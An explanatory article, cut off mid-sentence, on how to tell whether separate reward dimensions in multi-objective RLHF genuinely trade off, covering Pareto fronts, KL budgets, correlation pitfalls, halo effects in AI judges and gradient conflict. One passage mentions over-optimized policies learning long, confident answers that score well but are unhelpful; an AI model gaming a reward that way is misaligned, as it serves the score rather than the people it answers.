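# How to tell whether the separate parts of an AI model's reward trade off against each other

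## What does it mean for two reward dimensions to trade off?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. They score its answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the reward. Because a good answer has several qualities, many developers score each one separately, and each scored quality, such as helpfulness or concision, is a *reward dimension*. Two reward dimensions trade off when no available change to the model would raise its score on one without lowering its score on the other. Developers often see one score fall while another rises, but this can have other causes, some of which are easy to remove.

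Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest under their roof. The table gives four possible answers, with invented scores from 0 to 10.

| | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Concision | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wait until dusk, then spray wasp foam into the entrance from a few metres away. If you are allergic to stings, call a professional. | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| B | Pour petrol on it and set it alight. | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
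| C | I'm sorry, but wasps can be dangerous and I am not able to advise on removing a nest. Please look for guidance from another source, and take care. | 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| D | The advice in A, with a sympathetic sentence before it and an encouraging one after it. | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

A beats C on three dimensions and equals it on harmlessness, so a developer who cares only about these four qualities has no reason to choose C. The scores alone don't determine whether A or D is better. D is warmer but longer, so someone has to decide how much extra length is acceptable for the added warmth.

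### From scores to a trained model

The scores usually come from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human or AI judgements to give a response a number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard recipe. Judges see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns scores r₁ and r₂ that predict their choices through the formula

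P(judge prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Judgements are predicted to split evenly between two responses with equal scores, and 88% are predicted to go to the higher-scoring response when it leads by two points. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and a point of helpfulness from one reward model need not be equivalent to a point of tone from another.

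In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. During training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, an optimizer adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats. Each response's *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse it scored than expected, determines the direction and size of its effect on the policy. A measurement is *on-policy* if it uses responses sampled from the current policy. This distinction matters because the policy may write quite different answers after a week of training than it did at the start.

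Developers rarely let the optimizer chase reward without restraint. The usual objective, in Lambert's account, is

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the new policy favours responses that the starting model almost never gave. Training limits this divergence because a reward model only approximates what people want. According to Lambert, when training pushes too hard, the reward typically keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines, for instance because the policy has learned to write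 long, confident answers that score well but are unhelpful. Researchers call the limit on how far training may move the policy from its starting point a *KL budget*. A developer can impose it as a hard cap or indirectly, through the size of β.

A single overall reward would fit this scheme most easily, but there are two reasons to split it. First, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), optimizing a unified reward tends to favour whichever components are easiest to improve at the expense of the rest, and the single number hides this trade-off. Second, people disagree about what they want. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) points out that users give different weights to the same qualities, and that training on one averaged preference hides the disagreement. Public datasets now routinely supply separate scores. In HelpSteer, human annotators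 rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated them for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness.

An optimizer still needs a single number to maximize. Combining the dimensions into that number is called *scalarization*, and the usual method is a weighted sum. With equal weights of 0.25, answer D scores 7.5 and answer A scores 7.25, so training would push towards D. If the weight on concision is 0.4 and the other three weights are 0.2, A leads by 7.2 to 6.8. The weights reflect what the developer wants, not whether warmth and concision are hard to combine.

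### Dominance and the Pareto front

Economists and engineers use an idea named after Vilfredo Pareto to discuss that question without choosing weights. One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A dominates C, but none of A, B and D dominates another. B is undominated only because it is so short. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. At any result on the front, no dimension can rise unless another falls.

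Whether two reward dimensions trade off depends on which scores are attainable. Suppose adding "Good luck!" to the end of answer A raises tone from 5 to 7 and leaves concision at 7. The new answer dominates A, even though A itself hasn't changed. The same can happen with whole policies, where each point is a policy's average score on every dimension. Developers see only an *estimated front*, not the Pareto front itself. The estimated front consists of the best results that training runs have produced so far, and a better run can push it outwards.

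*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that weighted sums cannot reach points where the front bends inwards, whatever the weights. Suppose only three results exist on two dimensions: (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Neither of the extremes dominates (4, 4). But if the weights add up to one, (4, 4) always scores 4, while at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. A developer who trained at twenty different weights would never find the compromise and might conclude that none existed. Letting the policy randomize closes the gap, because a coin toss between the extremes averages (5, 5). However, a single network of limited size may not be able to imitate such a mixture well.

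### Conflict, harmony and independence

The terms for how two dimensions relate come from engineering. Robin Purshouse and Peter Fleming proposed them in a 2003 conference paper, *Conflict, Harmony, and Independence*, about evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by mutating and selecting candidates. The field needed such terms because, as of 1995, the overwhelming majority of methods for finding a best compromise had made no use of the dependences between objectives, according to *Multiple criteria decision making*.

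The same definitions apply to rewards. Two dimensions are in *conflict* when a change that improves one lowers the other, in *harmony* when it improves both, and in *independence* when it leaves the other unchanged. Purshouse and Fleming (2003) add, in their research report *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, that conflict and harmony can co-exist between the same two objectives in one problem. Both occur in the wasp answers. Going from B to C raises harmlessness from 0 to 9 and lowers helpfulness from 3 to 1, which is conflict. Going from B to A also raises harmlessness to 9, but it raises helpfulness to 8, which is harmony. Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here therefore depends on which change is meant.

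Ming, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Investigating Constraint Relationship in Evolutionary Many-Constraint Optimization*, define the distinction precisely for constraints, and the same logic applies to scores. Two dimensions are in *some* conflict if, for at least one pair of candidates, one candidate scores higher on the first dimension and the other scores higher on the second. They are in *total* conflict if this is true of every pair. The paper divides harmony into the same two grades.

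Two reward dimensions can conflict on some pairs of answers even when they are unrelated. For example, whether an answer uses British or American spelling varies separately from whether its facts are correct, much as each constraint depends on its own variable in Ming and colleagues' example of independence. Even so, in many pairs one answer will have the preferred spelling and the other will be more accurate, purely by chance. Ties aside, two unrelated scores order about half of all pairs in opposite ways. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares real reward models with this 50% level. In two pairs of reward models that judge summaries, the models ordered about 44% of responses the same way, which the paper treats as close to independence. Its reward models for dialogue, however, disagreed systematically.

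Total conflict is the other extreme, and it is rare. *On the Problem Characteristics of Multi-objective Pseudo-Boolean Functions in Runtime Analysis* (2025) points out that if every improvement on one objective worsens the other, no candidate dominates any other and all of them are Pareto optimal. A developer could produce this by rewarding long answers on one dimension and short ones on another. No training method could then be better or worse than another, because they could only reach different points on the same front.

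Most pairs of dimensions fall somewhere between total conflict and total harmony. If helpfulness were in total conflict with concision, and concision in total conflict with tone, helpfulness and tone would have to be in total harmony. Ming and colleagues show that when the conflicts are only partial, nothing follows about the remaining pair, so a developer has to measure it.

Comparing objectives only in pairs can also miss a trade-off among three or more. *Analysis of Objectives Relationships in Multiobjective Problems Using Trade-Off Region Maps* (Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin) gives an example with nineteen solutions scored on three objectives. It is easy to find solutions that score well on any two objectives, and no pair is strongly opposed overall. But none of the nineteen solutions scores above 50 out of 100 on all three.

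### Relations that hold only locally

Pinheiro and colleagues call a relation *global* if it holds across most or all of the space of candidates, and *local* if it holds only in some region of it. One of their examples is a curve on which two objectives conflict over the lower half of the range and rise together over the upper half. Averaged over the whole range, the two objectives seem unrelated.

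*Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) gives a simple example with two quantities to minimize and a single variable x. While x is below zero, raising it improves both quantities. Between 0 and 2, raising it improves one and worsens the other. The length of an answer can behave like x. Lengthening an eight-word reply may make it both more helpful and kinder, while lengthening a 300-word reply may make it kinder but less helpful, because the advice is harder to find.

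This example also explains why the relation tends to change during training. If harmony is still possible, the policy is not yet on the front. With two reward dimensions, any move from one point on the front to another is a conflict by definition. A policy that starts far from the front may therefore improve on both scores for a while and run into conflict later, even though the rewards haven't changed.

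However, conflict during training does not show that the policy has reached the front. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) defines *interference* as a decline in one dimension during joint training while another improves. It shows that an update that helps a dimension early on can harm it later because the policy samples different responses by then, and that this can happen even if the dimensions do not conflict on the global front.

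### Three situations that look alike

Suppose, then, that a developer trains for two dimensions and one of them falls. At least three different things may have happened.

The first possibility is *direct opposition*, where responses that do well on one dimension tend to do badly on the other. Tsoi and Dönmez trained Llama-2-7B to give more helpful and shorter answers, using ratings from HelpSteer. In 77% of the response pairs that had a clear winner on both dimensions, the more helpful response was also the more verbose one. The trained models did better on whichever dimension the weights favoured, but in the main setting no weight improved both. The opposition is still only partial, since the shorter response was more helpful in the other 23% of those pairs.

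Dimensions can also be unrelated and still share a *limited budget*. If the warmth of a model's answers and the correctness of its facts vary independently, both before and after training, the KL divergence of the whole policy is the sum of one part for warmth and one for facts. Under a fixed cap, the more KL divergence the policy uses to become warmer, the less it has left to become more accurate. A plot of the two scores would show a downward-sloping front, as it would if the two were directly opposed. But here the remedy is a larger budget, which lets both scores rise. A fixed number of training steps or a small model can have a similar effect.

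Finally, the loss may be *avoidable*, caused by poor data, a faulty reward or an ineffective optimizer. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback for helpfulness together with honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness, and in each case the second dimension fell below its starting level at every weight they tried. But the trained models had also begun to write up to 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of the answers repeated some four-word sequence. When the researchers generated answers again from the same models while blocking repetition, the average length roughly halved and the scores on both dimensions rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which suggests that repetition caused a good part of the apparent conflict. The same check barely changed the HelpSteer scores, where correctness and coherence had improved alongside helpfulness at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only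 once, so small differences between weights are not very reliable, but a shift this large in the same direction on both dimensions is hard to attribute to chance.

Narrow training data can also make two reward dimensions appear to trade off. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) attributes an apparent limit on how safe and helpful a model can be at once to a lack of diversity in existing training data. It reports an average gain of 4.6% in overall reward from making the data more diverse.

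### Genuine and apparent trade-offs

A trade-off is *genuine* if it lies on the Pareto front, and *apparent* if better data, reward design or optimization would remove the loss. Direct opposition usually produces a genuine trade-off, a shared budget produces one as long as the budget stays fixed, and an avoidable loss is an apparent one.

The phrase "for as long as the budget stays fixed" is no quibble. The Pareto front is a set of attainable results, and what is attainable depends on two choices: the class of policies under consideration (say, every setting of the parameters of one particular 7-billion-parameter network) and the budget. In symbols, the attainable set is

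{ (average r₁, average r₂) : policy in class Π, KL(policy ‖ starting model) ≤ B }.

Enlarging Π or raising B can add results to this set but never remove any. So a trade-off that is real for a small model on a tight budget may disappear for a larger model or a looser budget. A claim that helpfulness and concision trade off is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both Π and B.

With no cap on KL and a policy free to take any form, a trade-off exists only if, for some prompt, no single answer scores highest on every dimension. Otherwise the policy could give the best answer every time. With a tight cap, almost any two dimensions trade off a little. Lu and Jiang show, for a single training step, that the best policy under a KL limit multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. The best policy for helpfulness therefore reweights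 responses by helpfulness, the best policy for tone reweights them by tone, and the two policies match only if the scores rise and fall together. Under a KL cap, it is therefore more useful to ask how large the loss is than whether there is one.

Experiments also show this dependence on the class of policies. Lu and Jiang trained small models on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, comparing ten ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the ten improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a later model of similar size, eight of the ten improved all three under the same training procedure. The trade-off that most methods produced on the first model therefore did not carry over to the second. The eight failures also don't establish that the trade-off was genuine for the first model, because a better method might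 have improved all three.

Researchers look for trade-offs with four kinds of measurement. For *correlation between scores*, they score a collection of responses on two dimensions and calculate how closely the scores move together. For *gradient conflict*, they compare the parameter updates that would raise each score, usually by the cosine of the angle between them (the *gradient cosine*), which is negative when the updates are opposed. For *on-policy covariance*, they sample several responses to the same prompt from the current policy and calculate how two scores vary together across them (the *within-prompt covariance*). For *Pareto front estimation*, they train many policies with different weights or budgets and plot the best combinations of scores that the policies reach.

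## What does the correlation between reward scores show?

Correlation takes the least compute of these measurements because it needs no training run. A developer collects some responses, scores each one on every dimension, and calculates a coefficient between −1 and +1 for each pair of dimensions. A positive coefficient means that responses with high scores on one dimension tend to have high scores on the other. The coefficient describes the responses that the developer happened to collect, but whether two dimensions trade off depends on the responses that a policy could give. It is therefore often wrong to conclude that two dimensions are compatible from a positive coefficient, that they conflict from a negative one, or that they are independent from a value near zero.

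Three coefficients are in common use. Pearson's is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a single extreme response can move it a long way. Spearman's is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's compares responses two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same response wins on both dimensions and discordant if each response wins on one, and the coefficient is

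τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's coefficient is the closest of the three to the earlier definition of conflict. If there are no ties and two scores order a share p of the pairs the same way, τ = 2p − 1. Agreement on 50% of pairs therefore gives zero, and agreement on 75% gives +0.5.

For helpfulness and concision in the four wasp answers, Pearson's coefficient is −0.41, Spearman's is −0.21 and Kendall's is −0.17. Without answer B, the one about petrol, Pearson's shrinks to −0.19 and the other two become zero. Much of the apparent conflict between the two scores therefore came from answer B, which no developer would want a model to give.

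### Pooling prompts can reverse the sign

The correlation depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the choice of responses. Each cell in the table below gives an invented helpfulness score followed by a concision score.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Correlation within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 8, 10 | 9, 9 | 10, 8 | −1 |
| How do I get rid of a wasp nest? | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 | −1 |
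| How do I contest a will? | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | −1 |

For every prompt, the more helpful responses are less concise. Yet the correlation across all nine responses is +0.8, because easy questions allow answers that are both more helpful and shorter than hard questions do. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation is a poor guide to training because training changes the policy's responses but not its prompts, so the policy can't raise both scores by switching to an easier question.

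To fix this, the developer can subtract the average score for each prompt from that prompt's scores, then correlate what is left. This needs at least two responses per prompt. With exactly two, the coefficient for a single prompt can only be +1 or −1 (or undefined, if there is a tie), so the developer has to combine the differences from many prompts.

For some reward models, only the correlation within prompts is meaningful. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that when a reward model learns from comparisons between responses, its scores are comparable only within one prompt. Adding any function of the prompt to the scores gives an equivalent reward model. Two equivalent reward models could therefore produce quite different pooled correlations. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the arbitrary amount added for each prompt.

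The original HelpSteer data suggest that the difference can be large. Across all responses, helpfulness and verbosity have a Pearson correlation of only 0.26. But Tsoi and Dönmez found that the more helpful response was also the more verbose one in 77% of pairs, which would be 0.54 on Kendall's scale. Some of this gap arises because they counted only pairs with a clear winner on both dimensions and because the two coefficients measure different things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.26 would probably underestimate how often helpfulness and brevity conflict in these ratings.

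### Quality and allocation

Responses to the same prompt also differ in overall quality. A careless answer can be unhelpful, rambling and cold all at once. Suppose that two rewards depend on two unrelated quantities:

r₁ = q + a

r₂ = q − a

Here q is the overall quality of the response and a is how it divides its effort, so raising a moves effort from the second dimension to the first. Suppose q has variance 4 and a has variance 1. Each reward then has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance between them is 4 − 1 = 3, so their correlation is 3/5 = +0.6. But among responses of equal quality, only a varies, so every gain on r₁ comes with an equal loss on r₂ and the correlation is −1.

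In general the correlation in this example is

(variance of q − variance of a) / (variance of q + variance of a).

The sign of the correlation depends only on which of the two quantities varies more in the sample. Mixing responses from weak and strong models increases the variance of q, which raises the correlation. If a developer instead keeps only responses of similar quality and this reduces the variance of q to 0.25, the correlation is −0.6 with the same rewards.

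The correlations of +0.6 and −1 are both real. While the policy can still raise q, it can improve on both dimensions. Once q is as high as it can go, only a can change, and any further gain on one dimension lowers the other. The two scores can therefore be positively correlated today and still trade off on the Pareto front.

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals. An animal has limited resources, so the larger its offspring, the fewer it should be able to have, but field data often show no such negative relation. In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why. Individuals differ both in how much they acquire and in how they allocate it, and when acquisition varies a lot relative to allocation, the trade-off is hard to detect. Similarly, families with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars because they have more money, though any one family that spends more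 on its house has less left for a car. In the example above, q corresponds to acquisition and a to allocation.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) builds the same pattern into its theory of reward models. It assumes that people's overall preference correlates positively with the sum of the attribute scores, because better responses tend to improve several attributes at once. That is reasonable for a typical dataset, so we should expect positive correlations in such data whether or not the attributes trade off at the Pareto front.

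Comparing responses within a prompt doesn't solve this if the responses come from different sources. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues took the two responses to each prompt from different sources, which included models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters and some human writers. Differences in the sources' general ability therefore affect the within-prompt comparisons. Sampling all responses from the current policy avoids this problem. Within-prompt covariance on such samples is also mathematically linked to what training will do, because it approximates how a small reweighting of responses in favour of one score will change the other.

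A negative correlation can also mislead, because it reflects only the answers in the collection. If a collection contains only curt answers and warm, rambling ones, tone and concision scores will correlate negatively, even if adding "Good luck!" to the curt answers would raise their tone scores while barely lengthening them.

### Agreement that comes from the rater

So far q has been a property of the response, but it can also be a property of the person or model giving the scores. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the *halo effect*, a rater's tendency to form a general impression of someone and let it influence the ratings of separate qualities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51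 with physique.

Suppose two dimensions are in total conflict, with true scores of a and −a, and the rater adds the same general impression to both. If the impression has variance 4 and a has variance 1, the same arithmetic as before gives a correlation of +0.6 between the recorded scores. You can't distinguish this case, using the scores alone, from one in which some responses really are better overall, but here the policy can't improve overall quality.

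AI judges, which are language models that developers prompt to grade responses, behave similarly. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 grade summaries on four qualities, such as fluency and relevance. For most pairs of qualities, its grades were much more strongly correlated than human experts' grades were. Its grades for one quality sometimes matched the experts' grades for a different quality better than the experts' grades for the same quality. The researchers also read its written explanations and found that it considered other qualities when grading the intended one.

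In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four AI judges to compare models' answers to 500 difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, and the researchers concluded that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart. But strong models do tend to be both more correct and more complete, so some of the correlation could reflect real differences between the models.

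*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same five criteria on the same set of queries, found more structure. It applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, looking for a few hidden scores that could explain the correlations among the visible ones. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one factor, conciseness depended mostly on another, and safety depended little on any factor. The published figures imply a correlation of about +0.85 between correctness and completeness and about −0.28 between completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o's scores evidently reflected more than a single overall impression, though they separated style from correctness rather poorly.

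Measuring halo properly requires removing the agreement that real quality would produce. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this with twelve AI judges and 977 Brazilian exam essays, each graded on five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model of essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each competency, then correlated the remaining errors. Depending on the judge, the raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and the corrected ones from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli warns that raw correlations mostly reflect real differences in ability and are not evidence of halo on their own.

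He also compared the judges with trained human raters who scored the same traits on two sets of English essays. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and humans, found a larger halo in the judges, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. AI judges appear to have a substantial halo, but nobody has shown that it is worse than that of human raters.

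Asking for each score in a separate call helps reduce halo. In Sunkavalli's test on six of the cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts the same practice, citing the literature on halo in human ratings. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result, since a judge can rank models in the same order even as its halo shrinks.

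### Correlations in published reward data

*HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) give the clearest figures for human ratings of language-model responses. Both report how helpfulness correlated with each of the other four attributes, with all prompts pooled.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
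| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness is very high. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators rating the same response agreed at 0.79 for each attribute. If each final score averages three annotators and their errors on the two attributes are unrelated, that level of agreement would cap the correlation at roughly 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The observed value is slightly higher, which suggests that the errors are related, as they would be if an annotator's general impression affected both ratings, though the estimate is rough and the excess is small.

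Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50 because coherence scores hardly varied in HelpSteer2. The responses came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. An attribute that varies so little can't do much to predict another one. A developer who overlooked this might conclude from the drop that coherence and helpfulness had become less closely related.

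They suggest that the correlation for verbosity fell because annotators had become less impressed by length. It may also have fallen because the responses had tripled in average length, from about 500 characters to about 1,500. If extra words help a very short answer but hurt a long one, a sample with more long answers will show a weaker correlation, even if the annotators judge exactly as before. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the number of annotators per response, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

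High positive correlations can help identify qualities that a reward counts twice. If helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, giving each a weight of 0.25 in a scalarized reward comes close to giving one quality a weight of 0.5. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) prunes redundant grading criteria from lists that language models write and lowers the weight of highly correlated ones to avoid this double counting.

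ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate scores, goes further and removes a correlation. Its developers, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, found that most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so that any positively weighted combination of them would favour long answers. They therefore adjusted each score by the formula

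rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity,

choosing λᵢ separately for each score so that the Spearman correlation between the adjusted score and verbosity was zero on the UltraFeedback dataset.

Two dimensions can have zero correlation and still depend on each other, as the earlier example shows. Let r₁ = q + a stand for helpfulness and r₂ = q − a for verbosity. With Pearson's coefficient, the required λ is the covariance divided by the variance of verbosity, or 3/5, and the adjusted helpfulness score is 0.4q + 1.6a. This score is uncorrelated with verbosity across all responses, but among responses of equal quality the correlation is still −1. The adjusted score also now depends more on a than on quality. Because the method only removes the overall correlation in one reference dataset, the correlation can return if the trained policy writes responses with a different mix of quality and length.

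Researchers also disagree about what a given coefficient means. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) correlated five scores for generated images. The aesthetics score had correlations of −0.05, −0.07 and 0.01 with three of the others, which the paper calls "reward conflict", though such values would usually be taken to mean that the scores are unrelated on average. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) scored the actions of software agents on five dimensions, found that all correlations were below 0.47, and concluded that the dimensions were independent. But a correlation of 0.47 means that one dimension accounts for about 22% of the variance in the other, which is too much to call independence.

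A reported correlation may also be between something other than reward scores. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.46 between scientific rigour and chat, and suggests that the two may conflict. It breaks human preferences down into many component scores, then finds the weights on those components that best predict people's choices for each attribute. The −0.46 is the correlation between two such lists of weights. It means that features that predict a good answer in one part of a test set tend to predict a bad one in the other. But the chat and science prompts are mostly different, so a policy could adapt its style to each without scoring lower on either.

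### Conflicts that pairwise coefficients miss

*A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, 2025) proposes thresholds for Kendall's coefficient, calculated for each pair of objectives over a set of solutions in which none dominates another. A value below −0.5, meaning that more than three quarters of the pairs of solutions are discordant, indicates a trade-off. A value above +0.5 suggests that the two objectives could be merged. Objectives with values between these limits count as globally independent, but the paper stresses that local trade-offs may remain. The curve described earlier, with conflict in one half and harmony in the other, has a coefficient near zero, so its objectives would count as independent.

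These cut-offs do not transfer easily to reward scores. In the quality-and-allocation example, if q and a are normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of +0.6 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about +0.41. The rule would class the two rewards as independent, although they conflict totally at any fixed quality. Restricting the data to undominated responses, as Pinheiro and colleagues do, means the thresholds are informative only with three or more dimensions. With two, a response that scores higher than another on one reward must score lower on the other, so, ties aside, the coefficient is always −1.

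But with three or more dimensions, a conflict may not be between any particular pair, as with the nineteen solutions in the previous section. Pinheiro and colleagues also built a larger example, in which a knapsack with limited capacity is packed from a set of 1,000 items. Each item has four kinds of value, and the aim is to make all four totals as high as possible. In one version, the values are random and unrelated. In another, about four in ten items are valuable in two ways and nearly worthless in the other two. The pairwise coefficients are near zero in both versions.

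Two further checks tell them apart. The first is the range of each objective across the undominated solutions. In the random version, the range was about 24% of the maximum, so even the worst of these solutions was fairly good on every objective. In the special version, it reached 85%.

The second check is a *trade-off map*. The researchers set a threshold for each objective, marked every solution as good or bad on each one, and counted the solutions in each of the 16 combinations. They raised the thresholds until no solution was good on all four objectives. In the random version, solutions still appeared throughout the other combinations, including those with three good objectives. In the special version, no solution was good on more than two.

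A developer could draw the same map for helpfulness, harmlessness, concision and tone by counting the sampled responses that meet a minimum standard on each combination of the four. An empty cell would reveal a gap that the six pairwise correlations might not. It would not prove that the combination is impossible, because the policy may not have produced it yet. The result also depends on where the developer sets the standards.

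### Holding quality fixed

If variation in quality hides a conflict, an obvious remedy is to hold quality constant. *Partial correlation* does this statistically. With r₁₂ as the correlation between the two rewards, and r₁q and r₂q as their correlations with quality, the partial correlation is

(r₁₂ − r₁q × r₂q) / √((1 − r₁q²)(1 − r₂q²)).

In the example, both rewards have a correlation of 0.894 with q, so the formula correctly gives (0.6 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = −1.

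The method is fragile, however, because nobody observes q directly, and even a moderately noisy measure of quality hides most of the conflict. If a developer's quality rating has random error with variance 1, a quarter of the variance of q, the partial correlation is −0.11 instead of −1. If the error has variance 2, the partial correlation is +0.14, which has the wrong sign.

The developer also can't use the average of the reward scores as the measure of quality. If there are only two scores and their average is fixed, one can rise only if the other falls, so their partial correlation is −1. With four unrelated scores of equal variance, the partial correlation is −0.33 for every pair. UltraFeedback has four ratings, and controlling for their average would make them appear to conflict even if they didn't.

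*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) used partial correlation to study why an AI judge gave lower faithfulness ratings to harder and longer test questions. The judge wrote longer analyses of such questions, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. After controlling for the length of the analysis, the paper concluded that length accounted for the bias. That control was sensible because the length of a judge's analysis has nothing to do with the quality of the question. But if making a response warmer also makes it less concise by adding words, controlling for the response's length removes the trade-off that the developer wants to find.

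A more direct approach is to write *test pairs* that differ in one attribute and score both versions on every dimension. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 edit each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, with each edit meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. For example, swapping the order of sentences was meant to damage coherence, and misspelling words was meant to damage grammar. Human annotators checked the expected effects. A judge that separates the qualities should lower its score for the damaged one and keep the unrelated scores the same, but even GPT-4 confused some qualities.

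Such tests expose faults that checking agreement with human labels can miss. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scoring rules that ignored the quality being judged could still reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A reward model may therefore agree with people fairly often without measuring the quality it is named for.

It is hard to write a pair of answers that differ in only one dimension. Some of the edits by Hu and colleagues add unsupported details to a summary to damage its accuracy, but they also make it longer, so a judge can reasonably lower its concision score too. Because an edit can change several dimensions at once, a developer who makes answer A warmer should compare several ways of doing so. If one edit raises the tone score without lowering any other, and a reader confirms that the scores are right, then tone doesn't always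 conflict with the other dimensions. If twenty edits all lower another score, a trade-off becomes more plausible, but a better edit may still exist.

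## What do conflicting gradients show?

Unlike a correlation, which describes responses a model has already written, a gradient describes what training would do next. A language model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, billions of adjustable numbers. The *gradient* of a reward dimension lists how fast the policy's average score on that dimension would change as each parameter increases. Together, these rates give the direction of parameter change that raises the score fastest.

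The gradient cosine measures how far the gradients of two dimensions agree:

cos = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁ · g₂ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. The cosine is +1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A single update can sometimes improve two scores even when their gradients conflict, meaning that the cosine between them is negative. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 2) for helpfulness and (1, −1) for concision. Raising the first parameter improves both scores, while raising the second makes answers more helpful but longer. The gradients' dot product is 1 − 2 = −1 and their lengths are √5 and √2, so the cosine is −0.32. A small update along their sum, (2, 1), still improves both scores. The predicted change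 in each score is the dot product of its gradient and the update, times the step size. Before multiplying by the step size, this is 2 + 2 = +4 for helpfulness and 2 − 1 = +1 for concision.

With two reward dimensions and non-zero gradients, some small update improves both scores unless the cosine between them is exactly −1. If nothing else limits the policy, a cosine of −0.3, or even −0.9, means that the policy has not reached the Pareto front, so a negative cosine does not prove a genuine trade-off.

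### When opposed gradients do harm

Much of the later work on gradient conflict goes back to Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They studied networks that learn several tasks at once, each with a loss to minimize instead of a reward to maximize, which leaves the cosine unchanged. In their view conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own. They do harm when three conditions hold together:

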